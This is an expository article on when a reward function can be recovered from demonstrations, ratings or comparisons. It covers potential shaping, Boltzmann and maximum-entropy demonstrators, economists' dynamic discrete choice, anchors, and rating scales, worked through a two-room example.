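# When a Reward Function Can Be Recovered from Demonstrations or from Ratings

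## What it means to recover a reward function from data

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what a person wants from data about their behaviour or judgments. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person cares about more. The learner, usually a program, can observe what the person does (demonstrations), collect numbers for how good various actions are (ratings), or show the person two examples of behaviour and ask which is better (comparisons). Comparisons are a popular method and yield no numbers. Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the ordinary problem, in which a program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

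Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields ended up with closely related mathematics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions applications to workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Kang points out that such records of behaviour contain the situation, the choice and what came next, but not the reward, so the learner has to infer it.

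### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, and the definitions here mostly follow Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. At every step the world is in some state. The decision maker picks an action, and the world moves to a next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. Each such move is a transition. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations, which causes some confusion when the two literatures meet.)

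Rewards arrive step by step, and later ones count for less. The discount factor gamma, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The return of an episode is the discounted sum

return = r₀ + gamma·r₁ + gamma²·r₂ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a state, V(s), is the return someone can expect from that state by acting in the best possible way from there on. The advantage of an action compares it with that best course:

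advantage(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma·V(next state) − V(s)

If the next state is random, V(next state) is an average over the possible next states. The best action in a state has advantage zero and every worse action has a negative advantage, so despite its name, advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one.

A demonstration is a record of what someone did in each state. A rating is a single number someone gives to an action, an answer or a whole episode to say how good it is.

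### An example with two states

Picture a person with two rooms, L on the left and R on the right. In either room she can stay or switch to the other, and both actions always work. Gamma is 0.9 and every episode starts in L. She enjoys sitting in the right-hand room: staying in R pays 1 per step, and everything else pays 0. (The letter R is also the usual symbol for a reward function. "State R" and V(R) refer to the room, while R1, R2 and R* refer to reward functions.)

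The best plan in state R is to stay there forever, so V(R) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best plan in state L is to switch to R immediately. Switching gives no reward, and the value of R is discounted by one step, so V(L) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. We can compute the advantages from these values.

| State | Action | Reward now | Return if she acts best afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
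| L | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −0.9 |
| L | switch | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| R | stay | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 |
| R | switch | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −1.9 |

Three of the four actions give zero reward, but their advantages all differ, so her ratings depend on which quantity she rates. If she rates immediate reward, staying in L gets 0 and staying in R gets 1. If she rates how each action compares with the best action available in that state, the same two actions get −0.9 and 0. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so a learner that mistakes either kind of rating for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

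### What no amount of data can settle

To infer a reward function from data, the learner must assume what data a given reward function would produce. Skalse and colleagues write this assumption as a function f from reward functions to data, called the observation model. For one learner, f(R) might be the policy of a demonstrator who always takes the best action. For another, it might be the frequencies with which a fallible demonstrator takes each action, or the table of numbers that a rater would fill in. In each case, f(R) represents unlimited data, meaning the exact frequencies or the complete table, with no sampling error.

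Suppose R* is the true reward function. A sensible learner with unlimited data settles on some reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). Many reward functions may satisfy this condition, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. So the data cannot distinguish two reward functions R1 and R2 exactly when f(R1) = f(R2).

In the two-room example, let R1 be the reward function above, and let R2 be the same except that staying in L gives a reward of 0.5, so that she finds the left-hand room half as pleasant as the other. Under R2, staying in L one more step and then moving gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, which is less than the 9 she gets by switching at once. The best policy under both reward functions is therefore to leave L and then stay in R. If the demonstrator never makes a mistake, she behaves the same way under R1 and R2, so the learner can't tell them apart however long it watches.

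This problem differs from having too little data, although the two look alike in practice because both leave the learner unsure which reward function is right. Suppose the demonstrator does make mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. A common model of this is Boltzmann rationality, in which she picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of beta times its advantage. With beta at 1, she stays in L on about 29 percent of her visits under R1, where the advantage of staying is −0.9, and on about 40 percent under R2, where it is −0.4. Because f(R1) and f(R2) differ here, enough data can tell the two reward functions apart. Twenty observed choices in L would not reliably separate the two rates, but a thousand would.

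The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. Even then, no algorithm can distinguish two reward functions that f maps to the same output. The theorems don't cover how quickly a learner approaches the best achievable result as data grows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for instance, analyses this by splitting the finite-sample error into the error of estimating the demonstrator's policy and the error of learning values afterwards.

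### When ambiguity does harm

Leftover ambiguity need not be a problem. A learner who cannot decide between R1 and R2 has nothing to worry about if both lead to the same result in the end. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function. The ambiguity of the data source f is harmless for the use g if, for all reward functions R1 and R2,

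f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

The verdict belongs to the pair of f and g. It makes little sense to ask whether demonstrations are "enough" without saying what for.

The least demanding use of a recovered reward function is to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. R1 and R2 have the same best policy in the two rooms, so confusing them does no harm here. Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment most of the usual data sources are sufficient for this use, including episodes with exact returns attached and demonstrations under all three standard models of a demonstrator. The notable exception is error-free comparisons of behaviour, which show which behaviour is better but not by how much, and in some environments that isn't enough to find the best policy.

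Acting well in a changed environment requires knowing more about the reward. Suppose the door out of L jams, so that an attempt to switch rooms works only one time in ten. Under R1 she should keep trying, since L gives her no reward. Under R2 she should stay, because staying in L forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while trying the door until it opens is worth about 4.7. A learner that watched her act perfectly before the door jammed has no basis for choosing between the two plans.

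Economists care about this use because they want to predict what people will do under rules that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation over time, so past behaviour alone offers almost no guide to what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the car market under other rates. Their predictions are reliable only to the extent that the relevant preferences could be inferred from behaviour under the existing tax.

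Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, a reward function learned in one environment can have any values at all in another, wherever the probabilities of the action's outcomes have changed. This applies to the many data sources, including demonstrations, that depend only on each action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads with equal probability to the square straight to the right or to one of the two squares diagonally to the right. To use simpler numbers than Skalse's, suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of the three outcomes, while another gives −1 for the square straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, and both flip their signs for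 moves to the left. Both give the same average reward for each action, so they produce the same demonstrations. If the grid stops being slippery, going right gives a higher reward than going left under the first function, and a lower one under the second.

This theorem relies on letting the reward depend on the landing square, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The jammed door example does not, and neither does a second example from Skalse, in which only the discount factor, gamma, changes. Suppose a route has an optional stop, and we add 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the step after it. For someone with a gamma of 0.9, the two changes cancel because 0.9 × 100 = 90, so her behaviour stays the same. This is a case of potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged. For someone with a gamma of 0.8, the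 stop becomes more attractive by 10, which may be enough to change the best route. If 90 and 100 were scaled up, a much smaller change in gamma would have the same effect.

These are worst cases. A learner biased toward simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose the one with a stray +90 and −100 in it, and might do fine in the new environment. But its success would then depend on that bias, which the data do not justify.

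Stating what someone values is the most demanding of the three uses. Here g is close to the reward function itself, so almost any confusion between reward functions matters. R1 and R2 differ on whether the woman in the two rooms gets anything out of the left-hand one, which could matter to someone deciding whether to lock the door between them. Skalse argues that inferring the true preferences is crucial if the aim is to understand what a demonstrator wants, but not fundamentally important if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, so long as the inferred preferences help with the imitation. The Danish study also needed the true preferences, because it made claims about whether citizens would be better off and not just about which cars they would buy.

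*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, adds that payoffs can be inferred from choices only under assumptions about what options people had and what they knew. A commuter who never takes the tram may dislike trams, or may never have heard of the line. A model that assumes the first can predict her trips as well as one that assumes the second.

### Known and unknown observation models

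So far the learner has known f, meaning it knew either that the demonstrator was perfect or that she was Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1. In practice, learners only assume something like this. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and that their own results depend on the data coming from the assumed process. When the assumption is wrong, the learner still gets a well-defined reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, but it may not be the person's own.

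Small errors in f may be tolerable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when an expert's behaviour fits some reward function near the true one, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as that behaviour warrants. This includes the case of an expert who is noisier than the learner assumes. Her choices are identical to those of someone with the assumed amount of noise and proportionally smaller rewards, so the learner underestimates her rewards but gets their relative sizes right. It is much less clear what would limit the error if the learner knew nothing about the person's planner, the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour.

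The first remaining question is which reward functions are still possible after unlimited data if the learner knows the observation model. The second is whether the learner can infer anything about the reward function from the data if it does not know that model.

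## What demonstrations reveal when we know how the demonstrator chooses

Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, which is the simplest observation model. Even then, a reward function that gives the same reward whatever happens fits anything she does, because it makes every action optimal. Her behaviour is also optimal under a function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever she was seen to do and 0 for everything else. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already treated this sort of degeneracy as a key issue, because any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

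Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward remains consistent with the observed behaviour after any series of experiments in any number of environments. They also show that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise a person with no preferences, since such a person may happen to act exactly like someone who has them. They therefore accept any answer when the person has no preferences and require the right answer in all other cases.

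### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Skalse and colleagues get rid of the constant reward in a different way. They assume that when several actions are equally good, the demonstrator takes each of them some of the time. A woman with no preferences would then try everything, whereas the woman in the two rooms never stays in L. Under this assumption they prove that a perfect demonstrator fixes the reward function up to any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state. Formally, a new reward function is compatible with her behaviour if there is some function Ψ, which acts as a new value for each state, such that for every state and action

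average of [new reward + gamma·Ψ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(state),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others.

Many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour. If the rewards for her two best actions stay at 0 for switching out of L and 1 for staying in R, the reward for staying in L can be anything below 0.9, including minus a million, and the reward for leaving R can be anything below 1.9. The rewards for the best actions can change too if the others change with them. Doubling every reward wouldn't change what she does either, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards.

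In practice the learner sees episodes rather than a full policy, and a perfect demonstrator may never enter some states. If every episode had started in R, she would have stayed there and never shown what she does in L. As Skalse and colleagues note of such unvisited states, the reward in L would still be constrained, because L must not be attractive enough to draw her out of R. But L could still have the higher reward. If staying in L gave a reward of 1.1 per step, L would be worth 11, and moving there from R would be worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, just short of the 10 she gets by staying in R.

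### Potential shaping

A demonstrator who makes mistakes of a known kind rules out most of these alternatives. One family of changes survives, however, and its survival follows from a short calculation. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r at every step with

r + gamma·Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

This is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Over an episode that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to the return are

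[gamma·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + gamma·[gamma·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + gamma²·[gamma·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The gamma·Φ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −gamma·Φ(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every course of action that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the comparison between them does not change.

In the two rooms, take Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 5, with gamma at 0.9 as before.

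| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| L | switch | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 |
| R | stay | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| R | switch | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | −1.9 |

The value of R drops from 10 to 5 and the value of L stays at 9, but the advantages stay the same. The shaped reward still gives a quite different description of the woman, in which she enjoys walking from L to R far more than sitting in R, and hates walking back.

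In a more extreme case, Φ is the value function itself. The shaped reward for each action then equals its advantage, and every state has a value of zero. Someone with these rewards would not need to think about the future, because her immediate likes and dislikes would already lead her to the right choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that many learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this kind. They see this confusion between what someone enjoys now and what she does for later benefit as the field's main difficulty.

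### Why known mistakes help

If the learner knows the beta of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it can run her exponential choice rule backwards:

beta × advantage of an action = ln(frequency of the action / frequency of the best action).

With beta at 1, the woman's 29 percent rate of staying in L gives ln(0.29/0.71), or about −0.9. She leaves R on 13 percent of her visits, which gives −1.9. A perfect demonstrator would have shown only that both numbers are negative. Because she makes worse mistakes less often, we can infer how bad each mistake is from how often she makes it.

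This requires a lot of data as well as a known beta. The demonstrator takes an action with an advantage of −10 about once in 22,000 visits to the state, so for bad enough actions a fallible demonstrator is in practice about as uninformative as a perfect one.

Skalse and colleagues also cover the maximum causal entropy demonstrator, a common alternative in machine learning. She follows the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann-rational woman. But the Boltzmann-rational woman values each action as if she would act perfectly from the next step on, while the maximum causal entropy woman expects to keep choosing loosely and values variety in her choices for its own sake. In the two rooms, she stays in L on about a third of her visits instead of 29 percent, because the advantage of being in R is smaller for someone who will sometimes leave it. Interpreting the demonstrations therefore requires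 knowing which kind of demonstrator produced them, but with either kind, they determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, is any change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The two reward functions for the slippery grid in the previous section differ in this way. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, because an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the average. If rewards can depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution cannot change them, and potential shaping is the only ambiguity left.

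Cao and colleagues count how much that is. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action frequencies in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. Those n numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator and any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed behaviour. In the two rooms there are four rewards, two independent frequencies and two free numbers. One free number raises or lowers all rewards by the same amount, which never affects behaviour. The other is the gap between Φ(L) and Φ(R).

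### The economists' version

Dynamic discrete choice models explain the same frequencies without assuming that people make mistakes. In these models a person always takes the action that is best for her at that moment, but part of her reward is a shock the observer can't see, such as a mood or a piece of luck, so her choices look random to the observer. Kang proves that the choice probabilities are exactly those of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, and both models use the same scale. Records of states and choices are then not enough to distinguish the two models. Rawat and Rust favour dynamic discrete choice because they find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

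The models are the same, so the results about ambiguity are too. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice. He credits Cao and colleagues with stating the corresponding result for machine learning. This part of the theory looks settled. In both 2026 surveys, the open choices are about what to add to the data, and economists and computer scientists add different things.

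### The broken switch

Suppose the woman moves between rooms by pressing a switch that opens the door, and the switch in L breaks, so pressing it now leaves her in L. A program takes her place, starting in R, with rewards learned from watching her before the switch broke.

With the true reward, the program stays in R and earns 10. If it is instead given the shaped reward, stored as one number for each state and action, each press of the switch in L has a reward of 4.5, so pressing it forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. Leaving R has a reward of −5, so leaving at once is worth −5 + 0.9 × 45 = 35.5. Staying one more step first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 35.5 = 32.45, and staying forever is worth only 5. The program therefore leaves the room the woman likes and presses a dead switch forever, earning 0 under her own reward function.

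The 4.5 was a reward for arriving in R (0.9 × 5), and nobody arrives there any more. A learner that kept a separate reward for each landing state could still go wrong. The shaping formula gives 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for a press that leads back to L, but no press did that in the old world, so S′-redistribution lets the reward for that transition be anything. The demonstrations are equally consistent with 0, 4.5 and 400.

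Something similar happened to a simulated four-legged "ant" robot in a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe. The ant's reward came from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator is rewarded when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The resulting reward depends on how the training world worked. When the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs, it failed completely. A second ant, trained with a method that tries to separate the reward from a shaping term, found a new way to crawl.

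### Watching in more than one setting

The learner would have avoided the error that the broken switch exposes if it had been able to watch the woman in the broken world. There, both actions in L lead to the same place, so her choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. Under the true reward, both actions give 0 and she picks each half of the time. Under the shaped reward, pressing gives 4.5 more, and with beta at 1 she would press on about 99 percent of her visits. A few observations of her choices would therefore be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

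Amin and Singh studied this idea for perfect demonstrators whose rewards depend only on the state. Each environment adds a set of inequalities the reward function must satisfy, and a well-chosen environment rules out many of the reward functions that earlier ones allowed. The jammed door of the previous section would distinguish R1 from R2, because the demonstrator keeps trying the door under one and gives up under the other. If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the reward function up to its scale and an added constant, which is as far as is possible. If it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

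Recovering the reward takes fewer settings when the demonstrator is fallible and the noise is known. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are typically enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, if the environments or the discount factors differ in the right way. By the shaping argument, a wrong reward function fits the behaviour in both settings only if its difference from the true one is a shaping term in each. If constants are the only shaping terms common to both settings, any reward function that fits both differs from the true one by only a constant.

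Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical test. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors, with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The two settings suffice if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. The two-room example passes if the second setting is the one with the broken switch, or if it is the same pair of rooms with a less patient person in them. With gamma at 0.5, such a person would stay in L on about 38 percent of visits under the true reward and about 8 percent under the shaped reward.

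The reward function can be hard to recover in practice even when the test is passed. If the second person's gamma were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the condition would still hold, but the two reward functions would predict staying rates of about 29.1 and 28.1 percent. Telling these apart takes thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the two settings have to differ enough that errors in the estimated frequencies don't overwhelm the result. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and they give a separate condition for when those probabilities are estimated.

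The larger worry is the assumption that both demonstrators have the same reward function. This is plausible for one person in two environments, but less plausible for two people who differ in patience, since they may well want different things too.

A known deadline can replace a second setting. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so her choices show how much more reward one action gives than another in the same room. Her choices one step earlier then show how the rooms compare. Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and her actions allow enough variety in where she spends her time. In a deterministic world where she can stay in the starting state, a horizon one step longer than the shortest route to the farthest state is enough, so two steps are enough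 for the two rooms.

Some preferences stay hidden however many settings the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable from any number of experts if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the rest of the state and of anyone's actions, such as the weather, customer demand or stock market fluctuations. Suppose the woman enjoys sunny days. The sun adds the same amount to her return whatever she does, so it never affects her choices, even if the learner watches her in every kind of climate. The learner can predict what she does in the rooms without knowing that she likes the sun, but would need to know it to predict whether she would accept a house in a sunnier town.

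### Assumptions about the reward itself

Often the learner has demonstrations from only one person in one environment, so an assumption has to supply the missing information. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping usually adds different amounts to different actions in the same state, so most shaped versions of such a reward also depend on the action. Kang shows that the learner recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant Φ produces a shaping term that varies with the action in at least one state. Rolland and colleagues note that this is equivalent to their condition for two discount factors.

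The two rooms pass this test, but the woman doesn't fit the assumption of a state-only reward, because she gets a reward of 1 for staying in R and 0 for leaving it. Under a state-only reward, staying in L and leaving R would be equally bad mistakes, but her frequencies give −0.9 for staying in L and −1.9 for leaving R. No state-only reward fits her behaviour, so the learner could reject the assumption from the data.

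The second robot ant came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on this restriction. The method learns a score with a reward part and a shaping part, and is meant to carry only the reward part over to new environments. According to Kang's analysis, training recovers only the advantages, which the observed frequencies already contain. Splitting the score correctly requires state-only rewards, deterministic transitions, a condition on how the states connect, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The crawling ant is encouraging but is not evidence that the method finds the true reward in general.

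Economists usually assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the cost of doing so was assumed to be known. Kang reproduces Magnac and Thesmar's proof that an anchor is enough to recover the other rewards. How often the demonstrator chooses each action in a state shows how far that action's value lies above or below the anchor's. Since the anchor's reward is known, the values of the states satisfy an equation that contains no unknown rewards and has a single solution. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's total value leaves its reward.

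Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because some reward function will satisfy it whatever the person does. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". These judgments are compatible, and the first helps explain the second, because a wrong anchor never worsens the fit to the person's behaviour. If the learner assumes that switching rooms pays 0, which is true of the woman, it recovers her rewards exactly. If it instead assumes that staying pays 0, it has to use Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 10, and it concludes that she gets 9 from walking into R, loses 10 by walking out, and is indifferent to sitting in either room. This matches her behaviour perfectly but fails with the broken switch, just as before.

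A good anchor therefore needs support from outside the data. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction online, in which the anchor was the choice to stop reading, with its payoff set to zero from then on. That seems reasonable, though a reader who stops presumably does something else, which may have a payoff of its own.

A preference for simple rewards is weaker than any of these assumptions. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. Ramachandran and Amir later showed, as Rawat and Rust summarise, that this procedure amounts to a prior belief that rewards are sparse. If we count non-zero rewards for state-action pairs, this preference works in the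 two rooms because the true reward function has one and every shaped alternative has at least two.

Sparsity identifies the true reward function here because she happens to like only one thing. If staying in L also had a reward of 0.5, the true reward function would have two non-zero entries. A rival with a reward of 0.55 for staying in R and −0.95 for leaving L would also have two, and it would produce the same advantages. The absolute values of its rewards even add up to the same total, 1.5, so sparsity would give no reason to choose the true function over the rival.

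All these remedies assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator believes about the world. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities. Sometimes it makes more sense to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and inferred what the players believed about how serve direction affects their chances.

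Rawat and Rust point to recent results showing that the data can settle certain questions about new situations even when the reward itself stays ambiguous. Suppose both switches work and somebody adds 2 to the woman's reward for each step she sits in L. Under the true reward function, she should now leave R for L, and staying in R for one more step would leave her 0.8 worse off. The shaped reward function gives the same plan and the same loss, because the offer adds a known amount to the rewards and leaves the transitions unchanged, so the shaping terms still cancel.

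## What ratings reveal when we know what the numbers mean

With ratings, the learner can ask the woman to put a number on how much she likes the right-hand room, rather than infer it from her behaviour as it must with demonstrations. But when asked "how good was that?", she could report the reward of a single step, the return of a whole episode or the advantage of an action, and the learner can infer something different about her reward function from each. We assume for now that the learner knows which of these she reports, and that higher numbers mean better (an assumption with problems of its own).

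### Reward, return and advantage

The shaped reward function from the previous section, with Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 5, produces the same behaviour as the true one. Only some ratings would distinguish the two.

| What she rates | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for switching out of L | 0 | 4.5 |
| Return of an episode: switch to R, then stay there | 9 | 9 |
| Return of an episode: switch to R, switch back, then stay in L | 0 | 0 |
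| Advantage of staying in L | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Advantage of leaving R | −1.9 | −1.9 |

If she rates immediate rewards, one rating of a transition fixes its reward exactly, but the rewards of unrated transitions remain unknown. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, she would have to separately rate a press of the broken switch that leaves her in L. We also can't infer her patience from per-step ratings. If staying in L gave her 0.5, she would leave for R with any gamma above 0.5 and stay with any gamma below it, but her four ratings would be the same in both cases.

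Ratings of whole episodes from L cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Under the shaped one, switching to R gives 4.5 and each later step there gives 0.5, so the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as under the unshaped one. Shaping changes an episode's return only by −Φ(first state), and here Φ(L) is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, exact returns for every possible episode determine the reward function up to potential shaping that is zero at the start states, but do not constrain the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach.

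We can learn more about the reward from returns in two ways. One is to start some episodes in R, where staying forever has a return of 10 under the true reward and 5 under the shaped one. The other is to rate clips instead of whole episodes. Discounting shrinks the last shaping term to zero in an endless episode, but a term of gammaⁿ·Φ(last state) remains in a clip of n steps. A one-step clip is a per-step rating. Skalse and colleagues show that exact returns for clips of every length determine the reward of every possible transition. But the rater then has to count only what happens inside the clip and ignore whether it ends in a promising state.

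Ratings of advantage narrow down the reward function exactly as much as demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known beta. The learner can use the exponential choice rule to compute the demonstrator's choice frequencies from the advantages, or invert the rule, as in the previous section, to compute the advantages from the frequencies. Two reward functions therefore give the same advantages everywhere exactly when they lead to the same behaviour from the demonstrator.

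What remains open in both cases is potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and the proof by Skalse and colleagues is short. Take two reward functions with the same advantages, and let Φ(s) be the value of state s under the first minus its value under the second. Shaping the first function with this Φ makes its values match the second's. The advantages matched already, and together they determine each action's average reward:

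average reward = advantage + V(s) − gamma × average V(next state).

So the two functions differ at most by S′-redistribution. In the two rooms, the differences in value are 0 for L and 5 for R, the same Φ used to produce the shaped reward.

### When the zero point is unknown

Someone who rates steps from 1 to 5 hasn't told the learner which rating means a reward of zero, and misplacing the zero can change what the learner does. Suppose a task ends at a goal worth 10, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Reaching the goal in 3 steps scores 7, and reaching it in 10 steps scores 0. If the learner mistakenly adds 2 to every step's reward, each step has a reward of 1, and the scores become 13 and 20. A program trained on these rewards will take the longer route, and will avoid the goal entirely if it can.

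The same mistake is harmless in the two rooms because episodes there never end, so adding 2 to every reward adds 20 to every return, whatever she does. This constant is a form of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −20 in both rooms, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. In a task that ends, Φ must be zero at the end state, where no more reward arrives, so adding a constant at each step is not potential shaping.

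The zero point matters less for the other two kinds of rating. Adding 2 to the rating of each whole episode turns 7 and 0 into 9 and 2, and the short route stays ahead. With advantages, the learner can restore a lost zero by subtracting the highest rating in each state, because the best action has an advantage of zero by definition. This works even if the shift differs from state to state. (With language models, per-step rewards can be off by a different constant for each prompt, which is a separate matter.)

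An unknown unit doesn't matter for any of the three if the only aim is to find the best policy, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

### When only the order is known

Often we don't even know whether the gap between 3 and 4 stars equals the gap between 4 and 5. Suppose the woman rates three outcomes 0, 6 and 10. If the gaps between her ratings reflect how much more she values one outcome than another, a sure 6 beats an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5. Squaring the ratings keeps their order but turns them into 0, 36 and 100, and now the gamble averages 50 and beats the sure 36. A learner that uses only the order of her ratings therefore can't tell her whether to take the gamble or the sure outcome.

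This problem can arise even without chance. Suppose she can leave a building at once through a door, with a reward of −3, or take a longer way out in two steps, with a reward of −1 each. The long way has a total reward of −2, so it is better. If each of its steps had a reward of −2 instead, the total would be −4 and the long way would be worse. In both cases each step of the long way is better than the door, so ratings that convey only the order of single steps are the same.

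Skalse and colleagues show that how much the order reveals depends on the environment. In some environments, the order of all possible clips is compatible with any stretching of the reward scale that leaves zero in place. In others, an exact tie determines the scale except for its unit. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1.9, then with gamma at 0.9, doing the first twice is exactly as good as doing the second once. A rater who reports this tie reveals the ratio of the two rewards.

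### Why mistakes help in comparisons

The problem with the gamble comes back when a learner asks for comparisons instead of numbers. If a person always picks the clip with the higher return, however slight the difference, their choices reveal only the order of the returns.

If she sometimes errs, and errs more often when the clips are close, her answers reveal more. The usual model is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to two clips with returns G₁ and G₂. If p is the proportion of times she prefers the first, then

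G₁ − G₂ = (1/beta) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, and beta is 0.5. She prefers the 6 to the 0 about 95 percent of the time, and the 10 to the 6 about 88 percent of the time. The second gap is smaller than the first, which rules out the squared scale of 0, 36 and 100, where the second gap is larger. The learner can conclude this without knowing beta. The same effect made a fallible demonstrator more informative than a perfect one.

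Inferring spacing from her mistakes depends heavily on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If her attention wandered and she picked the wrong clip 10 percent of the time regardless of the gap, the learner could infer nothing about spacing from those mistakes. The learner also needs many answers to the same question to estimate p, particularly when she rarely errs.

A person who makes no mistakes can still reveal the spacing between her values if the learner asks her about gambles. The learner can offer her a choice between an outcome she rates 6 and a gamble that yields either an outcome she rates 10 or one she rates 0. If her ratings equal her values, she is indifferent when the chance of the better outcome is 60 percent. If her values are the squares of her ratings, she is indifferent at 36 percent. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic method for measuring utility.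 Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between gambles over whole episodes determine the reward up to a positive scale factor, potential shaping with the same potential at all start states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

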